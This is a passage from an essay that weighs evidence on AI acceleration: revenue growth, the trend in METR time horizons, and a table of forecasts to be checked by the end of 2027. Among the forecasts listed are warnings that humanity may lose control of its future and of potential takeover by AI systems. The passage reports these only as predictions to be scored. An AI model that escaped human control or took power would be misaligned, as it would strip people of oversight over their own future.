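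In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, chose a test based on revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and Todd said the crucial question was whether it could stay near that rate once the company earned most of the industry's revenue. If it did, AI as a whole would be accelerating. This test could count for or against an acceleration, although it would measure how useful customers find AI more than how much AI helps researchers.

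People who expect human-level AI soon can still expect some trends to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post whose median date for human-level AI was three years away, predicted that the growth of METR's time horizon would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. At the time, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post's reason for expecting this was that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing that once the share is large.

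METR changed its position, contrary to its earlier expectation, which is better evidence of open-mindedness than a change toward a view someone already favoured. In October it had also published the questions about acceleration that it thought the public needed answered, but the work at Anthropic was well under way by then, so this does not amount to choosing the questions in advance.

### What 2027 will test

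By the end of 2027, it should be possible to check these predictions at least partly. They come both from people who expect rapid acceleration and from people who doubt parts of it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive | During 2027 |
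| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | A little under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | That research is plausibly close to fully automated | End of 2027 |
| Lifland, quoted by Mowshowitz | Humanity might no longer be in control of its future | February to November 2027 |
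| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz | Potential takeover by AI systems | About May to November 2027 |
| METR | No sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress (low confidence) | Until about October 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Growth of the time horizon will probably slow | By the end of 2027 |

The two warnings about losing control will be the hardest to score, because neither comes with a probability and people use the phrase differently. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained, in a comment Mowshowitz reproduces, that some people mean human extinction and others a gradual loss of influence.

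The forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher are easier to score, but the result won't be strong evidence for one forecaster over another. If Lifland gives it 60% and Mowshowitz 45%, its arrival would favour Lifland by only four to three. Mowshowitz has also said he will be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slows AI development and nothing close to such a system exists by the end of 2028.

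Naam's figures allow a better test of his disagreement with the forecasters. If AI's ability to do real work at OpenAI doubles every four months, as the forecasters expect of benchmark tasks, sixteen minutes in October 2026 should become about two hours by October 2027. If it is still under half an hour, the benchmarks will have been a poor guide to the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The test requires OpenAI to keep publishing the data and measuring success the same way.
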